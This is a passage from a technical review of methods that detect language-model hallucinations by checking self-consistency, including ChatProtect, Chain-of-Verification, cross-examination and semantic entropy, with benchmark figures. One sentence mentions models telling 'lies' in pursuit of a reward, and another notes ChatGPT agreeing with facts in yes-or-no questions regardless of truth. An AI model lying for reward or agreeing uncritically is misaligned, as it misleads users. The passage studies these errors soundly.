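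The model made things up in response to 75.0% of 76 questions with false premises, and the same system reduced this to 2.6%. But the system also withholds 72% of its answers to ordinary questions, so it would avoid many of these errors just by withholding answers so often.

### Scoring facts instead of sentences

A sentence can combine a correct birthplace with an invented profession, and a single score for the sentence can't show which part is wrong. Bouchard and colleagues found that such mixed sentences are common. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote biographies, 72% of its individual claims were correct, but only 46% of its sentences were. For GPT-4o, the figures were 79% and 53%.

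FactSelfCheck, by Sawczyn and colleagues, breaks the response into facts before checking it. A language model lists the entities in the text and the relations between them, then rewrites each sentence as a set of triples such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). One version of the method extracts triples from the samples too, and scores a fact f by how often it appears:

score(f) = 1 − (number of samples that contain f) / N

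If 5 of 20 samples contain the triple, the fact gets a score of 0.75. Another version doesn't extract triples from the samples, but asks a language model whether the text of each sample supports the fact. This is the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT applied to facts. The program can score a whole sentence by taking the highest score among the sentence's facts, since one false fact makes the sentence false.

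This extra detail didn't help to find false sentences in GPT-3's biographies. The text version of FactSelfCheck scored 92.45, slightly below the 93.60 for SelfCheckGPT with the same judge. It did better at finding false facts, scoring 93.41 against 86.18 for SelfCheckGPT and 65.79 for random scores. Sawczyn and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison could seem unfair. SelfCheckGPT doesn't score facts, so they gave each fact the average score of the sentences that contained it. If a sentence has one true fact and one false fact, and neither appears elsewhere, both get the same score. Also, GPT-4o, not human annotators, labeled the facts by comparing them with Wikipedia.

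FactSelfCheck still raised many false alarms. At the threshold the researchers used, it flagged 95% of the false facts but also 47% of the true ones. SelfCheckGPT flagged about as many of the false facts but 68% of the true ones. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same biographies they tested on, so the results on new text could be worse.

On the second dataset, the version that counts triples scored highest at finding false sentences, with 48.52 against 46.91 for SelfCheckGPT. However, it scored only 80.21 at finding true sentences, compared with 78.30 for random scores and 88.39 for SelfCheckGPT. The measure may explain some of this. Sawczyn and colleagues note that a detector can get a high area under the precision-recall curve by giving everything the same score. Counting exact matches probably gives many facts a score of 1, because a sample can express the same fact as a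 different triple. The small lead is therefore not strong evidence that counting triples works better.

### Correcting or deleting what the check flags

Locating errors precisely can help a model fix them, but it doesn't give the model the right answers. Sawczyn and colleagues asked GPT-4o to correct GPT-3's biographies from memory. Without a list of errors, 23% of the sentences in the corrected biographies were true. This rose to 25% when GPT-4o got a list of suspicious sentences and to 31% when it got a list of suspicious facts, a relative increase of 35.5% over having no list. Even with the list of facts, 64% of the sentences were still false.

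Deleting doubtful claims requires no such knowledge. Bouchard and colleagues split responses into claims, scored each one by how strongly ten samples entailed it, and removed those with the least support. Removing half the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. Out of 100 claims, this would keep about 45 true and 5 false ones, and delete about 27 true and 23 false ones. The biography would be more reliable but much less informative.

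Their results also show roughly how well this kind of check works on models from 2024 and 2025. The best AUROC for single claims in biographies was between 0.73 and 0.80, depending on the model. For claims about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, it was between 0.67 and 0.72. For whole sentences, it never exceeded 0.716. A language model labeled each claim by comparing it with one Wikipedia article, so a true claim missing from the article could count as false. This may lower the scores somewhat.

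### The cost of sampling again

Drawing 20 samples requires generating 20 more biographies. The prompt version of SelfCheckGPT then uses a judge to check each sentence against each sample. A typical passage in the GPT-3 dataset has eight sentences, so this takes 8 × 20 = 160 calls. The text version of FactSelfCheck needs about 470, because it checks about 23 facts per passage against each sample and uses another ten calls to extract the facts. The version that counts triples needs only about 30 because it processes each sample once, though each call involves more text.

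The simplest way to save money is to draw fewer samples. On GPT-3's biographies, Sawczyn and colleagues found that both methods improved quickly up to five samples and only slightly after that. Bouchard and colleagues also found negligible gains beyond five samples when they compared sentences or claims with samples. Using five samples instead of 20 would cut the 160 calls to 40.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Memories*, instead reduced the computation needed for each sample. They noticed that a model's answers to the same question often start with the same words, such as "The capital of Brazil is". With Llama 2 7B, more than 70% of the pairs of answers shared an opening, and these openings made up more than a quarter of the words.

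When several samples begin with the same words, the model normally recalculates the probabilities for those words each time. Gao and colleagues store the probabilities from earlier answers instead. As long as a new answer matches the beginning of a stored one, the program draws the next word from the stored probabilities. It runs the model only once the new answer differs from all the stored ones. This doesn't change the distribution of the samples, because the same beginning always gives the same probabilities for the next word.

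Gao and colleagues added two shortcuts that do change the samples. If the model gave the stored word a probability above 0.8, the program reuses the word without drawing again. The program also identifies words that seem to contribute little to the answer, such as those that repeat the question, and multiplies their raw scores by 1.4 each time it reuses them. The first time, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.57. Both shortcuts make the samples more alike, which is risky for a method that depends on differences between them.

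The full procedure made sampling 1.9 to 2.8 times as fast on four sets of questions with two models. The AUROC hardly changed when averaged over several consistency checks, including ones that group answers by meaning, but individual results varied more. Gao and colleagues put the largest drop at 2.9%, but their results include a fall from 0.651 to 0.601 for SelfCheckGPT with Mistral 7B on one dataset. In another case, SelfCheckGPT improved from 0.612 to 0.645. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since each dataset had only 400 questions.

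Most of the saving comes from reusing stored probabilities. In a test that added the components one at a time, this reuse let the program skip 56.9% of the calculations with no loss of AUROC. Adding the two shortcuts raised the share skipped to 66.8% but lowered AUROC from 0.702 to 0.697.

These savings would probably be smaller for biographies than for the short answers that Gao and colleagues tested. Two long passages soon diverge, and the program can't reuse anything after the first difference, even if later sentences are identical. The method also doesn't reduce the 160 calls to the judge. It needs access to the model's token probabilities and stored calculations, so a developer who can see only a chatbot's text would have to rely on the provider to implement it.

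## How can questioning a model bring out a contradiction?

SelfCheckGPT samples whole passages, so whether a detail comes up again is left to chance. If only three of 20 new biographies give a politician's year of birth, the other 17 can't be used to check it. Several other methods ask the model about a particular detail and compare its answer with what it wrote before.

### What a contradiction proves

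If two statements contradict each other, at least one of them must be false, and we can know this without looking anything up. For example, if a model gives a researcher's year of birth as 1955 and later as 1960, at least one of those years is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right, because a model that says 1955 both times could be repeating a mistake.

The proof only works if both statements are about the same fact. "She moved to Paris in 1990" and "She moved to Paris in 2005" can both be true if she moved there twice. The hard part is getting the model to make a second statement about the same fact without repeating the first.

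### Hiding a detail and asking for it again

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, built ChatProtect, a system that turns each sentence into a fill-in-the-blank exercise. In their main example, ChatGPT wrote that the computer-vision researcher William T. Freeman was born in the United States on 15 August 1955.

A small language model first breaks this sentence into triples of subject, relation and object. ChatProtect then hides the object, which leaves (He; was born; _). It gives ChatGPT the name, the part of the description before the sentence, and the incomplete triple, and asks for one sentence that fills the gap. ChatGPT wrote that Freeman was born in 1960.

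Next, an analysing model, which can be the same model that wrote the text, explains whether the two statements conflict and then answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, it rewrites the original sentence without the conflicting detail. In this example, that left "William T. Freeman was born in the United States." ChatProtect goes through the text three times and then deletes any sentence that still conflicts.

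The gap matters because it fixes the topic of the new sentence but not its content. Prompts with the gap brought out contradictions in 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences. Just asking ChatGPT to continue the text brought out contradictions in only 5.1%, because the new sentence was often about something else. Asking it to rephrase the original sentence produced almost none (0.2%), since a paraphrase keeps the meaning.

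These contradictions occur even without random sampling. ChatGPT filled the gaps at temperature 0. When it also wrote the original text at temperature 0, ChatProtect flagged 17.4% of the sentences, compared with 18.3% at temperature 1. The answers can differ because the two prompts are different.

### Why ChatProtect doesn't pick a winner

Freeman was born in 1957, so both of ChatGPT's dates were wrong. The researchers checked ChatGPT's contradictions by hand, and both statements were false in 63.1% of them. Even a perfect method of choosing between the two statements would therefore find a true one only 36.9% of the time, while deleting the contradictory detail avoids having to choose.

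Removing conflicting information can delete a correct detail, because the user sees only the original statement, which may be the true one. Mündler and colleagues argue that removal always reduces falsehood, but this is right only for the two statements taken together. For example, the model Vicuna-13B correctly wrote that the television series Black Mirror started on Channel 4 in 2011 and later moved to Netflix. When it filled in the blank to produce a second statement, it wrote that the series debuted on Netflix in 2011. The revised sentence mentioned only the move to Netflix. If the original is the true statement in half of the cases where only one is false, revision would remove a correct detail for about 18% of the contradictions.

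### How often it works

The main test used 360 descriptions of 30 subjects from Wikipedia, written by four models, with ChatGPT as the analysing model. The table reports detection as an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Model that wrote the text | Sentences with a contradiction | Contradictions not verifiable online | Detection F1 | Contradictions removed |
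|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 27.5% | 79.9% | 76.3% |
| ChatGPT | 17.7% | 35.2% | 83.7% | 89.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 19.0% | 30.1% | 80.2% | 85.4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 22.9% | 20.5% | 78.6% | 82.7% |

The F1 scores measure how well ChatGPT's verdicts on pairs of statements matched the human verdicts, not how many false sentences ChatProtect finds. If a model gives the same wrong answer twice, it produces no contradiction to detect, so the error doesn't count as a miss.

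The test of how much information revision preserves has a similar limitation, because a sentence counted as informative if it didn't lead to a contradiction, whether or not it was true. By this measure, the revised texts had between 95% and 101% as many informative sentences as the originals. The figure can exceed 100% because revision can create new informative sentences.

ChatProtect also did better at finding false sentences than the BERTScore, question-answering and single-word versions of SelfCheckGPT, including when both methods had 20 samples. But the comparison left out the NLI and prompt versions, which did best in SelfCheckGPT's own tests, so it isn't clear that filling gaps works better than good repeated sampling.

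### The analysing model

Some models from 2023 were bad at even simple comparisons, such as between two birth years. ChatGPT found 83.2% of the contradictions in its own text, while Llama 2 70B found 45.8% of them and Vicuna-13B found 25.1%. When one statement gave a musician's birthplace as Nebraska and the other gave it as California, Vicuna-13B concluded that they didn't conflict, partly because both places are US states.

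A stronger model can also write contradictions that are harder to spot. GPT-4 found 82.1% of the contradictions in ChatGPT's text but 65.7% of those in its own. Mündler and colleagues observed that the differences between GPT-4's paired statements were often subtler.

ChatGPT's recall was 83.2% when it was asked for an explanation before its verdict, but 65.4% when it was asked a plain yes-or-no question. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) found a larger effect on a different task, in which models judged single sentences without a second statement to compare. GPT-4 Turbo detected 23% of the false sentences when it answered immediately and 58% when it reasoned first.

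Models trained to reason are probably much better analysers. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), researchers gave models contradictory information about where places were on an invented map. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini pointed out the contradiction 99% of the time, GPT-4o 15% and Llama 3 8B 9%. These puzzles can require combining several statements, so GPT-4o may still notice a simpler contradiction, such as two conflicting birth years.

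ChatProtect compares two versions of the same sentence, so it isn't designed to detect when the first and last paragraphs of a text disagree. Such conflicts seem harder to find. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o identified 79% of the documents that contradicted themselves, but also flagged 30% of those that didn't.

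### Cost, and the comparison with search

ChatGPT's descriptions averaged 259 tokens. Detecting contradictions took roughly 20,000 tokens per description (79 times its length), and mitigating them took roughly 23,000 (90 times). At 2023 prices, this came to 4 US cents per description for detection and 5 for mitigation. The cost is high partly because each prompt includes all the text before the sentence being checked, so total prompt length grows with the square of the text's length.

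For 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions, the annotators found nothing on Wikipedia or elsewhere online that could verify the conflicting information. In a similar case, Llama 2 70B described a German prince as known first for his conservative views and then for liberal policies. Neither Wikipedia nor a web search showed which description was correct, and ChatProtect deleted the sentence.

Models can still contradict themselves when they have retrieved text to work from. On questions from the dataset PopQA, ChatProtect flagged 18.2% of ChatGPT's answers without retrieval and 12.7% with it. The contradictions with retrieval often arose when the retrieved text was irrelevant or lacked the necessary fact. More recent models also make errors with search. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest configuration they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination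 rate of about 30% on difficult questions about law, medicine, research and coding. They didn't test whether further questions would have exposed these errors.

### Asking who wrote an invented book

An invented title may not contain a detail that a program can usefully hide. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) instead asked models for a related fact, who wrote the referenced work.

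They had six models each produce 1,000 titles of computer science books and papers. They counted a title as invented if a web search for the exact title found nothing. The share of invented titles ranged from 46.8% for GPT-4 to 76.7% for Llama 2 13B.

They then compared two ways of questioning each model about its own titles. In the direct method, they asked the model ten times whether the title existed and used the share of yes answers as the score. In the indirect method, they asked three times, in separate sessions, who wrote the paper, and had the same model estimate how much the lists of names overlapped. The idea comes from detectives, who question witnesses separately and ask them to describe what they saw. Two people making up a story can easily both answer yes to the same question, but they are less likely to invent the same details.

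In one example, a model answered yes when asked whether "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed. When asked who wrote it, the model named four people in one session and three entirely different people in another.

For ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, asking for the authors worked better than any direct question. For GPT-4, the two approaches worked about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.878 when asking for the authors and 0.887 with the best direct question. Combining them gave the best results for every model, but neither approach worked well on GPT-3 or the smaller Llama models.

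The indirect method fails when an invented title suggests a particular author. GPT-4 made up "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and all three times attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real textbook "Introduction to Operations Research". The method can also reject a real paper if the model has learned its title but not its authors.

More recent models still often invent references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 citations from ten models against scholarly databases. The share with no good match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Naser looked at whether a model cited the same work again when given the same prompt, rather than asking it about authors. Of the citations that appeared in at least two of three runs, 88.9% were real, compared with 58% of all citations in the audit. Of the works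 that three or more models cited, 95.6% were real. Well-known works are probably more likely to pass both tests, so the tests may be less useful for finding obscure papers.

### Cross-examination

A fixed question about authors works for references, but other claims need different questions. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had a second model choose the questions, as a lawyer does when cross-examining a witness.

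A model makes a claim, for instance that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. An examiner model writes questions about the claim, reads the answers and can ask follow-up questions, for up to five rounds, then decides whether the claim is correct. The same model can play both roles with different instructions. In the Hera example, the model answered that Hymenaeus is the god of marriage and Hera is the goddess, and the examiner rejected the claim.

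The researchers tested ChatGPT in both roles on four sets of factual questions. They ran three examinations of each claim and took a majority vote. An examination took six or seven questions on average. The examiner rejected 76–84% of the false claims, depending on the set, and 82–87% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18–36% of the false claims.

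Cohen and colleagues attribute much of this success to the follow-up questions. With GPT-3 in both roles, the full method's F1 score on one set was 78.0, and it fell to 68.3 without follow-up questions. A single examination with follow-up questions scored only 68.5, so most of the gain seems to come from running several examinations with different follow-up questions and taking a vote.

The examiner can only find a contradiction if the other model's answers disagree. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six) and gave the same wrong number when the examiner asked how many it has. The researchers read 96 examinations. In about 80% of those where the examiner accepted a false claim, the model had answered the examiner's questions incorrectly. They suggest that the model may hold a set of false beliefs that fit together. The prompt may also contribute, because it states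 that the questions are about the model's own claim, which could encourage the model to stay consistent.

The method did better on false claims that the researchers had asked the models to write. ChatGPT rejected between 87% and 99% of these, probably because it often knew the right answer. As with the gap-filling in ChatProtect, questioning is most useful when the model can produce something that conflicts with its first answer.

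Even vague prompts can sometimes bring out a contradiction. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) continued conversations that began with a false answer, using prompts such as a request to reflect on the conversation so far. The models tended to waver and reverse their positions. One model named *The Book of Mormon* as a satirical musical about L. Ron Hubbard, then acknowledged a few turns later that it had contradicted its earlier answer.

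### Answering without seeing the draft

A model that can see its earlier mistake is more likely to repeat it. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced Chain-of-Verification, a method in which the model checks the facts without seeing its first answer.

The model first writes a draft, then writes questions that would test it. In the "factored" version, it answers each question in a separate prompt that contains neither the draft nor the other questions. Finally, it revises the draft using the answers. For example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where Clinton was born, it answered Chicago, so it left her out of the revised list.

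Dhuliawala and colleagues tested lists like this with Llama 65B. Only about 17% of the names in its lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. Recalling the birthplace of a named person is presumably easier than thinking of people born in a given place. The model may therefore know enough to reject a name it wrongly listed.

The best version for these lists raised precision from 0.17 to 0.36. It removed 77% of the wrong names, reducing the average per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also removed 36% of the right names, reducing their average from 0.59 to 0.38.

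The results were better for biographies, where an automatic fact-checker measured what share of the facts had support.

| Method with Llama 65B | Supported facts | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Questions and answers in one prompt, with the draft visible | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Each question answered separately, without the draft | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| The same, with an explicit comparison against the draft | 71.4% | 12.3 |

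With the last version, the average number of unsupported facts per biography fell from roughly 7.3 to 3.5, while supported facts fell from roughly 9.3 to 8.8. Hiding the draft and separating the questions added about 3 percentage points, and adding a step in which the model explicitly compares each answer with the draft added almost 8. On this task, comparing the answers with the draft therefore helped more than making the answers independent.

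Open questions also worked slightly better than yes-or-no questions on another set of lists, with a precision of 0.22 against 0.19. The researchers observed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a fact in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true. *Cross-Examiner* (2025), which tests whether a model's later answers fit its explanations, still uses yes-or-no questions. These questions make the expected answer easy to check, but the tendency to agree could hide some contradictions.

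Asking about one fact at a time may also help because models seem to judge short answers more accurately than long texts. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), two Llama models judged their own short trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long texts. Separate questions can't supply knowledge the model lacks, though. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers in specialised fields such as engineering, where a model needs detailed and current information.

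*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) trains models to question themselves. The model answers a question, asks and answers a related one, then reconsiders the original question and abstains if its two answers to the original question disagree. This training could also teach the model the false answers in the examples, so the researchers excluded those answers from what the model learned to predict, but kept the steps that detect the conflict.

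On trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B originally answered 79.9% correctly and 14.8% incorrectly. After one version of the training, it answered 75.0% correctly and 10.1% incorrectly. Abstaining when repeated samples disagreed gave 58.4% correct and 2.1% incorrect answers, which prevented many more errors but withheld far more correct answers. The trained model needs no outside facts when it runs, but the researchers used questions with known answers to train it.

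### Re-asking only the key facts

*Consistency Is the Key*, from November 2025, presents ConFactCheck, a method that uses a simpler set of questions. A program marks the names, dates and similar items in a text as key facts. For each one, a small model writes a question whose answer should be that fact, and the main model answers it at a low temperature. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, judges whether the new answer matches the original.

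If a text states that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006, the method asks the model for the years. The model answers 1978, 1986 and 2022, so the method flags the years. If the model's answer matches the text, the method then checks the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at that point. If a statistical test can't distinguish them from an even spread, the method treats the model as unsure and flags the fact anyway. A sentence's score is the share of its key facts that the method flags.

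The next table compares ConFactCheck with the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT, which used 20 samples. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve.

| Test set | ConFactCheck, Llama 3.1 8B | SelfCheckGPT, Llama 3.1 8B | ConFactCheck, Qwen 2.5 7B | SelfCheckGPT, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ Open (search questions) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
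| WebQA (short factual questions) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3's biographies | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Both methods average 0.785 over the eight results. ConFactCheck does best on WebQA and worst on the biographies. GPT-3 wrote the biographies, so a different model had to answer the questions about them, which may have put ConFactCheck at a disadvantage.

ConFactCheck is also somewhat faster than SelfCheckGPT. On NQ Open, it made 3.8 calls per answer on average and took 9.5 seconds with Llama, compared with 13.4 seconds for SelfCheckGPT. But on WebQA with Llama, SelfCheckGPT got the same score with five samples as with 20, and with five it took 8.4 seconds. ConFactCheck was more accurate there but took slightly longer, at 8.8 seconds.

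Much of that accuracy comes from the second step, which needs token probabilities. Without this step, the score on WebQA with Llama falls from 0.66 to 0.56, close to SelfCheckGPT's 0.54. Across the three question sets and both models, the first step alone averages 0.72, compared with 0.74 for SelfCheckGPT. A developer who can see only a chatbot's text would therefore gain little accuracy by re-asking key facts instead of sampling again.

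The choice of key facts matters little. When the researchers picked random words instead of names and dates, the average score on the questions fell by only about 0.01.

A bigger problem is that a different answer isn't always a contradiction. The paper gives a hypothetical example that starts with the true statement that Argentina won the World Cup in 2022. The question used to check the year is "When did Argentina win the World Cup?", and the model correctly answers 1978, 1986 and 2022. The judge marks this as a mismatch because the original statement gave only one year.

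## How does semantic entropy measure disagreement in meaning?

Checking a model's consistency by repeating a question requires distinguishing answers that differ in meaning from those that differ only in wording. Semantic entropy does this by grouping the model's sampled answers by meaning, then calculating how widely they spread across the groups. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the method in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* in 2024.

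Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is 0 when one outcome has all the probability and highest when every outcome is equally likely. In an example by Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy of the wordings is still 0.94, even though the model now puts 0.9 of its probability on one city. Treating both versions of "Paris" as one answer lowers the entropy to 0.33.

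### Grouping the answers

Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other. The program puts the question before each answer, because "Paris" alone isn't a statement and can't entail anything. It checks both directions because "Ulm, Germany" entails "Germany", but not the reverse.

The program compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. Ten answers need 9 comparisons if they all mean the same thing and 45 if they all mean different things. Kuhn and colleagues made these comparisons with a small natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which they checked against 300 hand-labelled examples. It was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a supplied passage. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, whose classifications agreed well with those of human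 raters.

### Two ways to weight the groups

Once the program has groups C_1, C_2 and so on, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ_i P(C_i) ln P(C_i)

The grey-box version calculates P(C_i) from the model's token probabilities. Long answers have lower total probabilities than short ones, so the program gives each answer s, with N tokens, a weight based on its average log-probability per token:

w(s) = exp((1/N) Σ_t ln p(s_t))

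P(C_i) is then the total weight of the answers in the group divided by the total weight of all the answers. The 2023 paper instead averaged −ln P(C_i) over the groups, so a rare meaning counted as much as a common one. In the Paris example, this gives 1.20 instead of 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues found that weighting the groups by probability works much better.

The black-box version, called discrete semantic entropy, only counts answers. If n_i of M answers fall in a group, then P(C_i) = n_i / M. Suppose a model answers ten times where a politician was born, and says Leeds six times, Bradford three times and York once. The entropy is

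−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms would give the result in bits, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Sizes of the groups among ten answers | Discrete semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

The score depends on how the answers spread over all the groups, not just on the share of the largest one. An even split between two towns scores lower than the Leeds example, even though its most common answer has a smaller share.

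The discrete semantic entropy of ten answers can't exceed 2.30. A model that guesses evenly among 365 birthdays has a true entropy of 5.90, so a small sample misses much of the spread. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that discrete semantic entropy underestimates the true value, and that correcting for unseen meanings makes it better at detecting wrong answers.

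### The test in *Nature*

Farquhar and colleagues used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school mathematics. Some datasets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld these passages because the models made too few errors with them. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families.

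Each model generated one answer at a temperature of 0.1, and GPT-4 marked it against a reference answer. The model then generated ten more answers at a temperature of 1 for the entropy calculation. The next table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, after showing it the sampled answers and some marked examples | 0.698 |
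| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

Grouping by meaning therefore added about 0.10 to the AUROC. The discrete version performed about as well as the grey-box one, so the method works nearly as well for someone who can see only a model's text.

Much of the signal comes from the number of different meanings. In the 2023 study, a model with 30 billion parameters gave an average of 3.89 meanings in ten answers to trivia questions it got wrong, and 1.89 for those it got right. Counting meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. The difference was larger on questions about a supplied passage, where counting gave 0.66 and semantic entropy gave 0.77.

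Ignoring the wording could discard useful information. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* by training classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was right. For Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to trivia questions, a classifier that used only the meanings of 20 sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.871. Adding token probabilities raised this to 0.884, and adding internal activations raised it to 0.908. The activations helped most with errors the model made confidently. Variation in wording among answers with the same meaning was only weakly related to correctness, which supports ignoring it.

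The spread of answers may also reflect the model's internal state before it starts writing. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained simple classifiers to predict high semantic entropy from a model's activations, including those from before the first word of the answer. This is a white-box method, but it avoids most of the computation that sampling requires.

### Answers that are wrong and arbitrary

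Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, Llama 2 70B answered that the protein STARD10, which transports lipids, inhibits the mTOR pathway. In other samples, it answered that the protein organises the cell's skeleton, regulates genetic recombination or breaks down lipids.

Besides learned misconceptions, this definition leaves out "lies" a model tells in pursuit of a reward and systematic failures of reasoning, which can look the same to a user. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that semantic entropy is 0 when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

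Semantic entropy detects confabulations almost by definition, since both depend on answers changing when the model is asked again. Its practical value depends on what share of a model's errors are confabulations. The AUROC of 0.790 covers all wrong answers, so it doesn't measure that share. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations must be a major category of error, because the classifier trained on activations could learn to detect other errors too and still did worse. But that classifier had only 400 training examples per dataset, which could also explain its poor results.

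A high score doesn't show that a particular answer is wrong, either. When a model alternates between two targets for the drug sotorasib, one of them is correct. Semantic entropy gives one score to the question, so it can't indicate which answer to trust.

### Splitting biographies into questions

Semantic entropy suits answers that make a single claim. Two biographies of the same person will almost never entail each other, and even a single regenerated sentence may be about family when the original was about work. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turned each claim into questions.

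The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. GPT-4 split the biographies into 150 claims, and the researchers found that 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The researchers calculated the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers plus the original claim, then averaged the result over the six questions. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a word such as "unknown", that question got the highest possible score.

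The program used a looser test for grouping here, counting two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and they didn't contradict each other. For example, "Germany" could match "Ulm, Germany".

This procedure detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also had a higher AUROC than showing GPT-4 the new answers and asking it to judge the claim, though that baseline did slightly better only when the system withheld more than a fifth of the claims. With just 45 false claims, small differences are weak evidence. The procedure needs 18 new answers per claim, or roughly 130 per biography. Most of its errors came from the questions, which sometimes didn't address the claim's main point.

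### Other reasons for a high score

Some questions have more than one right answer. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, give the example of asking in 2023 when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. Both 2017 and 2018 are reasonable answers, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. A model could give each answer half the time and get a semantic entropy of 0.69 without making an error. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that several valid answers raised the scores of every uncertainty method it tested.

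Ambiguity in a question can raise the uncertainty score. When *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) clarified questions it classed as ambiguous, the average score of Llama 3 8B fell from 1.87 to 1.18. Clarification reduced the score less when the problem was missing knowledge. But *Why Don't You Know?* found that models often settle on one interpretation, so ambiguous questions scored lower than questions the models got wrong. An ambiguous question might therefore get a low score even though the model has misunderstood the user.

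A separate measure of ambiguity can help distinguish these cases. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that such a measure improved error prediction, but the method needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear.

The grouping step also makes mistakes. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave "1 October 1998" and others just "1998". The program put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. The program can also group answers with different meanings, which makes the score too low. In a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer.

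Longer answers make exact agreement less likely. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to general-knowledge questions and the number of groups they formed. If ten sampled answers to a question each form their own group, the discrete score is 2.30 whether the model is confident or guessing.

### Measuring partial agreement

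Lin and colleagues replaced the groups with a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair of answers. Their best version averages the probabilities that each answer entails the other. "Ulm, Germany" and "Germany" would get about 0.5, since only the first entails the second.

These similarities form a graph in which each answer is a point and each similarity is the strength of a link. An answer's degree is the sum of its similarities to all m answers, including itself. Dividing this by m gives a confidence score for the answer, and one minus the average confidence gives an uncertainty score for the question. In the Leeds example, if matching answers have a similarity of 1 and the others 0, the confidence is 0.6 for Leeds, 0.3 for Bradford and 0.1 for York. The uncertainty is 1 − (6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1)/10 = 0.54. Unlike semantic entropy, this method also ranks the individual answers.

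Another of their measures gives a fractional count of the meanings. With W for the table of similarities and D for the degrees, it uses the eigenvalues λ_k of a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

U = Σ_k max(0, 1 − λ_k)

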